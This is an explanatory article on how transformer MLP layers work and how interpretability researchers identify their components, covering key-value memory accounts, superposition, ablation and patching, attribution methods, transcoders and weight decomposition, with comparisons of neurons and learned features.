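# What MLP layers do in transformers, and how their roles are established

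## What is an MLP layer, and what roles have been proposed for it?

A transformer language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Many papers call the MLP layer the feed-forward layer. Its formula is short, but researchers disagree about what the layer accomplishes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), which compares the circuits behind grammar with those behind other uses of language, calls the role of MLPs "rather contested".

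### The layer and its formula

The residual stream is the running vector at a token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Every attention and MLP layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a search for neurons tied to recognisable features in seven models, describes the stream as the communication channel between layers. After the last block, the model multiplies the vector by an output embedding matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because MLP layers work on one position at a time, the MLP layer at the token "Jordan" can't use information about a preceding "Michael" unless an attention layer has already copied it to that position.

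Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the MLP layer as a sum over neurons, and studies as recent as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still start from their version. With the bias terms included, it reads:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,v_i + c,\qquad a_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x+b_i)$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. Its key $k_i$ is a vector of reading weights, and the dot product $k_i\cdot x$ measures how far the input $x$ points in the key's direction. The bias $b_i$ sets a threshold. The nonlinearity $\sigma$ suppresses what falls below it: ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and GELU is a smoother function of nearly the same shape. The result $a_i$, the neuron's activation, scales its value $v_i$, a vector of writing weights as long as the residual stream.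 The constant $c$ goes in whatever the input. (Attention layers have "keys" and "values" too, but the terms are unrelated.)

*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) studies GPT-2 Small, which has 12 MLP layers. Each layer expands the 768 entries of $x$ into 3,072 neuron activations, then compresses them back to 768 numbers.

Many newer models use a gated MLP instead, in which each neuron reads the input twice and multiplies the two readings:

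$$a_i=\sigma(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

A gated layer's output is still a sum over neurons. At GPT-2 Small's dimensions, it would need three matrices of 768 by 3,072 weights, while a plain layer needs two. A plain GELU activation never drops below about −0.17, so a neuron in effect either adds its value vector or contributes nothing. A gated activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its value vector for one input and subtract it for another.

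Geva and colleagues estimate that MLP layers contain two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, counting roughly $8d^2$ weights per MLP layer and $4d^2$ per attention layer, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. In the illustrated lesson *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson (2024) counts 116 billion of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in the MLP layers. The fraction is lower in small models because token embeddings make up more of the total. GPT-2 Small's MLP layers have about 57 million of its 124 million parameters.

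### One neuron, several descriptions

In his lesson, Sanderson builds a neuron that supplies the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. Let $x_1$ measure how strongly the residual stream points in a "first name Michael" direction and $x_2$ how strongly it points in a "surname Jordan" direction. Each is 1 when its name is present and 0 when it is absent. Attention has already brought the first name to the surname's position. The neuron's key is the sum of the two directions and its bias is −1, so its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$.

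| Name | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-1$ | Activation | Layer adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | "basketball" |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | nothing |

The value vector points in a "basketball" direction. A later attention layer can carry this information to the end of the sentence, where the model has to name the sport. The same value vector could also encode "Chicago Bulls" and the number 23.

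A linear layer could not do this. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from the Google DeepMind interpretability team, that for any linear function $f$ of the two name tokens, $f$(Michael Jordan) + $f$(Tim Duncan) = $f$(Michael Duncan) + $f$(Tim Jordan). A linear layer would therefore give as much "basketball" in total to the two invented players as to the two real ones.

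The same arithmetic fits three descriptions of the neuron. If we focus on the value vector, the neuron is a stored association, with the name as the trigger and the sport as the content. If we focus on the key and the threshold, it is a logical AND that computes whether two conditions both hold. If we look only at whether the activation is zero, it is a switch that adds "basketball" to the residual stream or leaves it out.

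*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) argues that any matrix multiplication can be described in two mathematically equivalent ways. Computing each output as a weighted combination of inputs suggests that the layer combines features, while using each input to scale a stored row of weights, then summing the rows, suggests recall. To make the distinction measurable, Beckmann proposes a ratio for each output feature, which is the largest absolute weight leading into it divided by the sum of all such absolute weights. A value near 1 would indicate recall, and a value near 0 would indicate combination. In the example, "basketball" scores 1 if no other neuron writes it, and the "Michael Jordan" activation scores 0.5 because two equal weights feed it. Beckmann reports no measurement of the ratio on a trained model, so it does not yet settle any dispute.

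### Why real neurons are harder to read

In the example, one neuron is dedicated to one person, which is rare in real layers. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each respond to a feature of Python code and a feature of romance novels. Since a text is hardly ever both, other information in the residual stream would indicate which feature had activated a neuron.

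Polysemantic neurons follow from superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions to hold them. A space of 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more nearly perpendicular ones, and their number grows exponentially with the dimension. Sanderson originally showed 10,000 directions packed into 100 dimensions at 89 to 91 degrees from one another, but withdrew the demonstration after finding an error in the code. He passes on a reader's calculation that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions can hold well over 40 billion directions at 85 degrees. Superposition also causes interference, in which a feature that is present also slightly activates others whose directions overlap with its own.

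Superposition in the residual stream is a form of compression. It is more complicated among neurons because the nonlinearity also acts on the overlapping features, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this case is less well understood. It is still an open question how much superposition hampers the study of single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks built to undo superposition.

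### The basic measurements

The easiest way to inspect what a neuron writes is vocabulary projection, which multiplies the value vector $v_i$ by the output embedding matrix to find the tokens that score highest. In the example, "basketball" should rank near the top. The method assumes that a vector in an early layer means what it would mean at the end of the model. Geva and colleagues call this assumption naive, and in the lower layers of their model the projected tokens showed almost no relation to the text that activated the neuron.

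Other methods intervene in the computation. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure what changes. They may set a neuron's activation to zero or, since zero can be an unusual value for that neuron, to its average over many texts. This choice can greatly affect the result. The Google DeepMind team found a neuron that responds to baseball players, and the model's loss on those players rose from 0.167 to 0.284 when they substituted the average and to 0.559 when they substituted zero.

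Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. For example, one could take an MLP layer's output at "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan and insert it at "Phelps" in a sentence about Michael Phelps. If the model then predicts basketball, the inserted vector carried information about the sport. Model editing instead changes the weights, so it affects every later run.

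To say how much an intervention matters, researchers compare the model's predictions before and after. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over next tokens departs from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ is the altered one, and the sum runs over all tokens $t$. The result is zero when the two are identical. Perplexity compares predictions with the actual text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as one that assigns equal probability to 20 tokens. Accuracy is less sensitive than either measure. The Google DeepMind team note that it changes only when the correct answer stops being the top prediction, whereas loss and KL divergence also reflect smaller damage.

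### From a list of roles to three accounts

In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues listed the roles then being proposed for MLP layers. One was a key-value store, which would look up facts such as the Eiffel Tower's location. Other neurons might compute Boolean functions such as AND, or use saturation to combine many weak hints that a text is Python code into a nearly yes-or-no signal. Disambiguation neurons would separate the English "die" from the German article. Neurons in early layers would assemble word pieces into concepts (detokenization), and neurons in late layers would break concepts such as "Eiffel Tower" back into the four tokens that the model has to output (retokenization). Some neurons might correct the errors of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and others might only manage space in the residual stream, for example by holding back "is in Paris" until a layer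 needs it.

These roles overlap. Gurnee and colleagues observe that a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" may write both "is Eiffel Tower" and "is in Paris", and so both detokenize and store a fact. Most of the proposed roles, and most of the debate since, fall under three accounts.

The storage account is the claim that MLP weights hold particular associations, which matching inputs retrieve. Geva and colleagues introduced its vocabulary. Meng, Bau and colleagues made it more specific in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, where they argued that factual associations correspond to localized computations that can be edited directly. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes how to write a table of facts into MLP weights by formula, with no training, so that a transformer can use them for recall. This shows that an MLP layer can store facts,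 but not whether training produces the same arrangement.

According to the processing account, MLP layers transform information into a usable form, for example by combining "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of one person. The facts about that person may be stored elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues (2026) lean towards this account in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, where they call the layer a "dynamic computational engine", although they also describe general-purpose neurons that pass information to specialised ones.

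That last idea belongs to the routing account, in which MLP neurons act as switches that determine how the model processes a token. Balogh argues for this account in GPT-2 Small. *Darkness Visible* (2026), a study of that model's last MLP layer, contrasts routing with storage and describes the layer's contribution as "not knowledge retrieval but routing". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also compare the MLP layer to a switchboard, but they mean that its wiring encodes facts, so theirs is a storage account.

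In their pure forms the accounts predict different results:

| Account | Ablation | Editing | Inputs the model has never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Removing the neurons behind one fact damages that fact and spares unrelated ones | Changing their weights replaces the fact, with few side effects | A new name retrieves nothing specific to it |
| Processing | Removing a component damages every task that needs its transformation | A change affects a whole class of inputs, and no single fact changes alone | The transformation works on new names as well as on familiar ones |
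| Routing | Removing a switch gives some tokens the wrong treatment; other tokens barely change | A change moves the boundary between treatments and leaves their content intact | New tokens receive the treatment of familiar tokens with similar properties |

The editing column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a successful edit shows that changing weights in one place can alter the answer but doesn't show that the model stored the fact there. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, an overview of this research, summarises work in which a fact changed after edits to weights away from where tracing had located it.

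Testing a model on unseen inputs separates storage from processing more cleanly, provided the inputs contain no clues to the answer. For example, a surname typical of one country lets a model guess a person's birthplace without having stored anything about them. Even good test cases can give mixed results. The Google DeepMind team considered a two-stage mechanism in which early MLP layers give every name a distinctive code and later ones look up the code. If the early layers only assigned codes, they should treat famous and invented names alike. In the model the team studied, however, famous names already produced larger outputs in the early layers, so those outputs depended partly on what the model had learned about people.

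### Why a bottleneck can look like a store

Ablation measures how much a trained model depends on a part while it runs, as *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) notes about its own experiments on small models. A model can depend as much on a part that the relevant information has to pass through as on a part that stores a fact.

Two hypothetical models both complete "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball". In model A, an MLP neuron detects the full name and writes "basketball". In model B, the corresponding neuron writes only a vector that identifies the person, and a later layer's weights convert that vector into "basketball". Ablating the neuron makes both models fail on the sentence, but it removes the fact only from model A. Model B still has the fact in the later layer's weights, but nothing activates it.

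Testing other facts about Jordan does not reliably distinguish the two models. Model B loses his team and shirt number as well, because the later layer needs the same identifying vector to look them up, but model A loses them too if its neuron's value vector contains them. Patching the neuron's original output back in restores the answer in both models. The models differ in what that output contains. In model A, "basketball" is readable from the residual stream immediately after the neuron writes to it, and in model B only after the later layer. A stricter test would ablate the neuron and insert the identifying vector by hand, which would restore the answer in model B but not in model A. A switch that enables a later lookup would resemble model B in the ablation experiment, and distinguishing it from a processing step would again require examining what the neuron writes.

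An ablation that does little or no damage is also ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues removed single neurons whose activity tracked people's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, and saw very little effect on the model's ability to classify those people. They could not tell whether the neurons only responded to a fact that an earlier layer had already computed, or whether other neurons duplicated their work. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports ablation experiments on factual recall in which removing one layer caused others to change their output and partly make up for the loss. The total effect of an ablation can therefore understate what the layer contributes in the intact model.

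## What counts as a component of an MLP layer, and how is one found?

To ablate or patch part of an MLP layer, researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. Neurons are the units built into the architecture, but many are polysemantic, so much of the field has preferred units learned by an auxiliary procedure, which either rewrites the layer's activations as sparse features or splits its weight matrices into small pieces. Others group neurons that fire together into communities. Any role assigned to a unit is an artifact if the unit itself is only an artifact of the method used to find it.

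### Neurons ranked by attribution

Neurons are useful units only if a manageable number of them accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, whose 32 MLP layers have 458,752 neurons in total. They used pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent", which calls for "is", and "The parents", which calls for "are". They sought to explain the gap between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. For each of four sentence templates, they selected neurons using 300 pairs and tested the selection on 40 others.

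Ablating several hundred thousand neurons one at a time would be slow, so they estimated each neuron's influence from gradients:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i)=\big(a_i(x)-a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $x$ is the original sentence, $x'$ is its partner and $m$ is the score gap. The first factor measures how much the neuron's activation differs between the two sentences, and the second measures how fast the gap changes with that activation. Later nonlinearities make this slope vary with the activation, so its value at one point may misstate the effect of a large change. Integrated gradients, which other researchers have used to look for neurons behind single facts, averages the slope at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each requiring a backward pass through the model.

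They got better rankings from a method called RelP, which needs one pass. When computing gradients, RelP treats the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the sigmoid factor of each gate as constants, which makes the model linear around that input. It also halves the gradient where a gated neuron multiplies two readings, so that the product isn't counted twice. These changes affect only the ranking, and they tested the selected neurons on the original model.

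That test treats the top-ranked neurons as a candidate circuit $C$ and computes its faithfulness:

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The intact model has an average gap of $m(M)$. Setting every neuron outside $C$ to its mean activation gives $m(C)$, and setting all neurons to their means gives $m(\varnothing)$. Faithfulness is computed from these three values, and a faithful circuit scores near 1. Completeness is computed the same way for all the neurons outside the circuit, and a score near 0 means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. The paper's abstract gives the circuit size as an order of magnitude, $10^2$. Sparse autoencoder features did no better at the same circuit size.

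Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because many of them used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as the neuron baseline. In this experiment, circuits built from output entries had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity explains the difference, because it acts on each activation separately and so makes individual activations meaningful units. Nothing comparable singles out the output entries, since one could in principle rotate the residual stream and adjust the weights that use it without changing the model's behaviour.

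Agreement is a narrow task, and every example has an obvious counterfactual sentence. But activations kept their advantage when Arora and colleagues dropped the counterfactual and measured each activation from zero, and the researchers also traced two-step questions about state capitals in the same way. A more serious limit, which they concede, is that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Passing 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 top-ranked neurons.

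### Features learned from activations

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few learned vectors. If $x$ is the input of the MLP layer and $y$ its output, both compute

$$\hat{y}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j+b,\qquad f=\mathrm{TopK}(Ez+c)$$

and training minimises the squared distance between $y$ and $\hat{y}$. Each feature $j$ has an encoder vector, which is a row of $E$, and a decoder vector $d_j$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Some versions use a penalty on activity instead, and a variant called JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

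A sparse autoencoder for the MLP output sets $z=y$, so it encodes and reconstructs the same vector, while a transcoder sets $z=x$, so it has to predict the layer's output from its input. In effect, a transcoder is a wider and sparser MLP layer that imitates the original, and its encoder and decoder vectors act as a neuron's key and value. One public transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has 262,000 features for a layer of 10,240 neurons, but on average only about 47 of the features are active on a token.

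Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced transcoders for circuit analysis in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). A sparse autoencoder can show which features are present in an MLP layer's output, but tracing what caused those features still requires going through the original layer. A transcoder replaces the layer and makes each feature's dependence on the input explicit.

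*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) builds on this by using transcoders to draw attribution graphs. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, runs a prompt, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. The operations between one active feature and the next are then all linear, so a source's influence on a target is the source's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector, carried along the frozen paths, with the target's encoder vector. Features are the nodes of the graph and these influences are its edges. Additional error nodes represent the part of each MLP output that the transcoder failed to reproduce.

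Their transcoders were cross-layer, meaning that each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for that layer and each later one. A single node can then represent a computation that the original model spreads over several layers, which shortens the graph. But the graph may then show one layer doing some work that other layers do in the original model. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a hint of this in two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature relied on its decoder vectors for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. They describe the result as preliminary.

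### Pieces of the weight matrices

A transcoder describes the layer through functions that the layer itself does not contain, so it is hard to tell which weights to change in order to alter a behaviour. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make this objection and propose to divide the weights instead. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

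$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

The parameter subcomponent $c$ measures its input along $v_c$ and writes the result along $u_c$. $\Delta$ is the part of the weight matrix that the sum of the subcomponents leaves out. In an MLP layer, the method splits the matrix of keys and the matrix of values separately. A neuron's key is a rank-one piece whose $u_c$ points to that neuron alone, but a subcomponent can write to many neurons. There can also be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

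Since infinitely many sums add up to the same matrix, the method has to specify what makes a good one. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

| Requirement | Meaning | How training imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter faithfulness | The pieces add up to the original weights | $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small |
| Minimality | Each input needs as few pieces as possible | A penalty on the estimated importance of every piece |
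| Mechanistic faithfulness | The necessary pieces suffice, whichever of the others are also present | Random and adversarial ablations of the others |
| Simplicity | Each piece does as little as possible | The rank-one form, and a further penalty on pieces that many inputs need |

An auxiliary network estimates the importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent at each token position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with importance 0 can be multiplied by anything from 0 to 1 and the output should stay about the same.

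Some of the masks are random. Others are adversarial, meaning that an optimiser searches for the combination that does the most damage. The adversarial masks are needed because two components can push the output in opposite directions on some input and cancel out. Removing both then changes nothing, so a test that ablates all supposedly unimportant components together could class both as unimportant. An adversarial mask that removes only one of them exposes the error.

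The same requirement works against feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks a broad feature into several narrow ones. In the extreme, a transcoder could give every training example its own feature. If VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the masks would still partly switch on the copies marked as unnecessary, which would distort the output. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they trained for comparison, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size.

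Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its 24 attention and MLP matrices, eight of them in MLP layers, yielded 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 were in use, and an average token position needed 205. When the model ran only on the subcomponents with non-zero importance, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition withstood only a weak adversary. The KL divergence rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search to 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but acknowledge that the decomposition is "not at all robust" to the longer search.

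At a given sparsity, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders that replaced all four MLP layers. However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's output. The advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues matched the training objectives, although VPD did better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

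It is doubtful that VPD works in larger models yet. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it with an intruder task. A language model sees four texts that activate one component and a fifth that activates a different one, and picks the odd one out. Random guessing would score 20%. VPD's subcomponents scored 37% on an MLP matrix in GPT-2 Small, 20% on one in Gemma-2-2B and 22% on an attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B. Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each piece of the weights to a feature learned from activations, and it trains on the output of the matrix under study instead of the model's final prediction. Because they were testing a competing method, and on only one matrix per model, an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Still, when they trained VPD on a local target like their own, its score on Gemma-2-2B rose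 only to 25%.

Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder satisfies their definition of a parameter decomposition, because it too pairs each direction it reads from with a direction it writes to, and activates only a few pairs at a time. The boundary between learned features and pieces of weights therefore depends partly on which training target the researcher chooses.

### Many transcoder features are neurons

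If neurons and transcoder features were unrelated descriptions, researchers would have to choose between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that they overlap heavily in later layers. To compare them, they first had to define the key of a gated neuron, which reads its input twice. When the gate reading is large and positive, the nonlinearity hardly alters it, so

$$a_i\approx(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \nabla_x a_i\approx(u_i\cdot x)\,g_i+(g_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

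If $u_i\cdot x$ and $g_i\cdot x$ are similar in magnitude, the activation is most sensitive to the direction $u_i+g_i$ when $u_i\cdot x$ is positive and to $u_i-g_i$ when it is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each gated neuron as two units, one that adds the value vector and one that subtracts it.

They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder vector matches one of these keys and its decoder vector matches the value of the same neuron. A match means a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Most features fall well below this threshold for both vectors, while the neuron features form a separate cluster. A neuron's activation also predicts very well whether its matching feature fires.

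The table gives results for transcoders of equal width, about 262,000 features, at two-thirds of the depth of four Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1% | 82.8% |

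The two shares differ so much because neuron features fire more than ten times as often as the rest. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in the dictionary share to the larger number of neurons in bigger models. Duplication must also contribute, because the layer has only 43,008 units even when each neuron is counted twice, and the 27B transcoder has about 97,000 neuron features, more than twice as many.

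The pattern extends to other model families but is weaker. Neuron features supply between 47% and 58% of activations in four Qwen 3 models at the same relative depth, and only 38% in a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B. They are also less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations starts near zero and exceeds half only from about the middle of the model. The same is true in attribution graphs, where neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of layers for all but one transcoder, and at most 33% in early layers.

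In the Gemma models, the features that fire most often have matching neurons, but most features in the dictionary do not. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) also reported that most transcoder features have no similar neuron. That earlier result seems to contradict the finding here because it counts features regardless of how often they fire.

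### What happens when training starts again

A feature that reflects the structure of the layer should reappear when researchers repeat the training with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed. They then looked for features whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding vector of a feature in the other run.

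| Dictionary size | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Other features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

More than 90% of neuron features reappear in most of these runs, compared with about 9% of the other features in the smallest dictionary and about 1% in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that wider transcoders yield few new stable features, and note that the total of 22,000 is close to the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. However, their table shows that stable features that do not match a neuron increase fivefold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, where they slightly outnumber the neuron features. Some of them may have fallen just below the similarity threshold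 for matching a neuron, but the results don't support the view that only neurons recur.

These transcoders also show how much the result depends on the training recipe. Neuron features supply only 13% to 25% of their activations, compared with 64% for the public transcoder for the same layer. The stricter threshold in the seed experiment may account for part of the gap. The public transcoder also uses JumpReLU, while these use TopK, and Shabalin and Piotrowski do not fully explain how such choices affect the result.

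Another test compares the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer. A Jacobian is the matrix that gives the change in each output entry for a small change in each input entry. A transcoder that works like the layer it imitates should respond to small changes in a similar way. At layer 22, the similarity between the two Jacobians was only about 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical up to size, so even the full transcoder poorly predicts how the layer responds to small changes. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

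### Neurons and transcoders succeed at different tests

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a few strongly active neurons account for most of an MLP layer's effect. They kept the $k$ largest neuron activations in each layer, with $k$ between 32 and 128, and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence from the original predictions was high, and the error in reconstructing the MLP output exceeded the variance of that output, so always guessing the mean output would have been closer. They then trained a linear map to correct each layer's pruned output. With this correction, the KL divergence was lower than with transcoders, but the reconstruction error was still much higher.

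Both results can hold because reconstruction error counts every deviation in the layer's output vector, including those along directions that later layers hardly use, while KL divergence counts only those that affect the prediction. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison favours neurons in one respect, because the corrective map was trained partly on KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained to reconstruct activations. It still shows that the pruned neurons retain enough information for good predictions if their output is rescaled and mixed.

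Transcoders do better than neurons on narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the neuron or feature that best detected each. Neurons separated texts with the pair from texts without it almost perfectly, with a mean score of 0.988 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But the text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the word pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons were responding mainly to something else that helped distinguish the test sentences. A dictionary with hundreds of thousands of features has room for one that represents a single word pair, while a layer of 10,000 neurons does not. The results also depend on how the transcoder is trained. In Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder found the pair in 2.6% of cases, and a version trained to work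 at several dictionary sizes found it in 21.7%.

The advantage shrinks or reverses on broader concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the best single neuron with the best single transcoder feature on 113 classification tasks, such as sentiment, language and toxicity, and neurons scored higher on average in all eight models. Ye and colleagues found similar scores for neurons and learned features on a standard benchmark suite for sparse autoencoders. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a classifier reached an accuracy of 0.85 using the activations of either sparse autoencoder or transcoder features, and 0.83 using those of neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy was 0.88 with either sparse autoencoder features or neurons.

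This agreement is less impressive because untrained models also score well. Ye and colleagues ran the same classification test on transformers with random weights, and the neurons in these models reached 0.80 and 0.84. A method can evidently score well without finding anything that the model learned in training. The benchmark shows that learned features have little practical advantage on such tasks, but it can't establish which kind of unit, if either, the model uses.

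Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are weakly active. In another test by Shabalin and Piotrowski, a language model had to decide which of two units an unseen text activated. It did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when it was shown only the strongest examples of each unit, but noticeably worse for neurons when the examples came from the whole range of activation. Part of a neuron's polysemanticity is therefore in the weaker activations that pruning discards.

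### A test case with known units

Researchers cannot check a proposed component of an ordinary language model against a known right answer. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a small model that allows this check. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK step allows only eight to be active at a time, which made the neurons specialise. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell which texts activated it with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well.

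The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with the same number of features and active features as the layer. For each true value vector, they found the closest learned vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. The sparse autoencoder scored lower even though its task was easier, since its input is the vector it has to reconstruct, and a perfect solution existed. It evidently learned other vectors that reconstruct the output nearly as well. The transcoder still scored higher when the researchers changed the number of active features or the method of enforcing sparsity.

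This is good evidence that imitating a layer's computation recovers its units better than reconstructing its output. But it is also a reason for caution about transcoders, because the average match was well below 1 even with the right number of features and the right sparsity, in a layer designed to suit the method. In a model whose units are unknown, a researcher also has to guess the dictionary size and sparsity.

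In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues deliberately produced polysemantic neurons by training an ordinary dense MLP layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, and each sparse neuron had most of its effect on about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron combined neurons associated with body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. The dense neurons' weights also resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. A dense layer can therefore hold many specialised units in mixed form, as in the superposition hypothesis. The experiment forced this compression, so layers trained in the usual way may compress less.

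### Are the remaining features real?

A transcoder feature that matches a neuron is also a unit in the original model's weights, so researchers can test it there directly. Whether the other features count as components of the MLP layer is unsettled.

Several findings suggest that many of these features are artefacts. They rarely reappear when training is repeated with a new seed, and in Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders they stay close to their random starting point. The median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder vector before and after training was 0.48, compared with near zero for neuron features. Starting the encoder vectors at neuron directions instead raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. Very different sets of features can therefore do equally well on the training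 objective. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a similar result for sparse autoencoders, in which versions whose vectors could barely move from random directions scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

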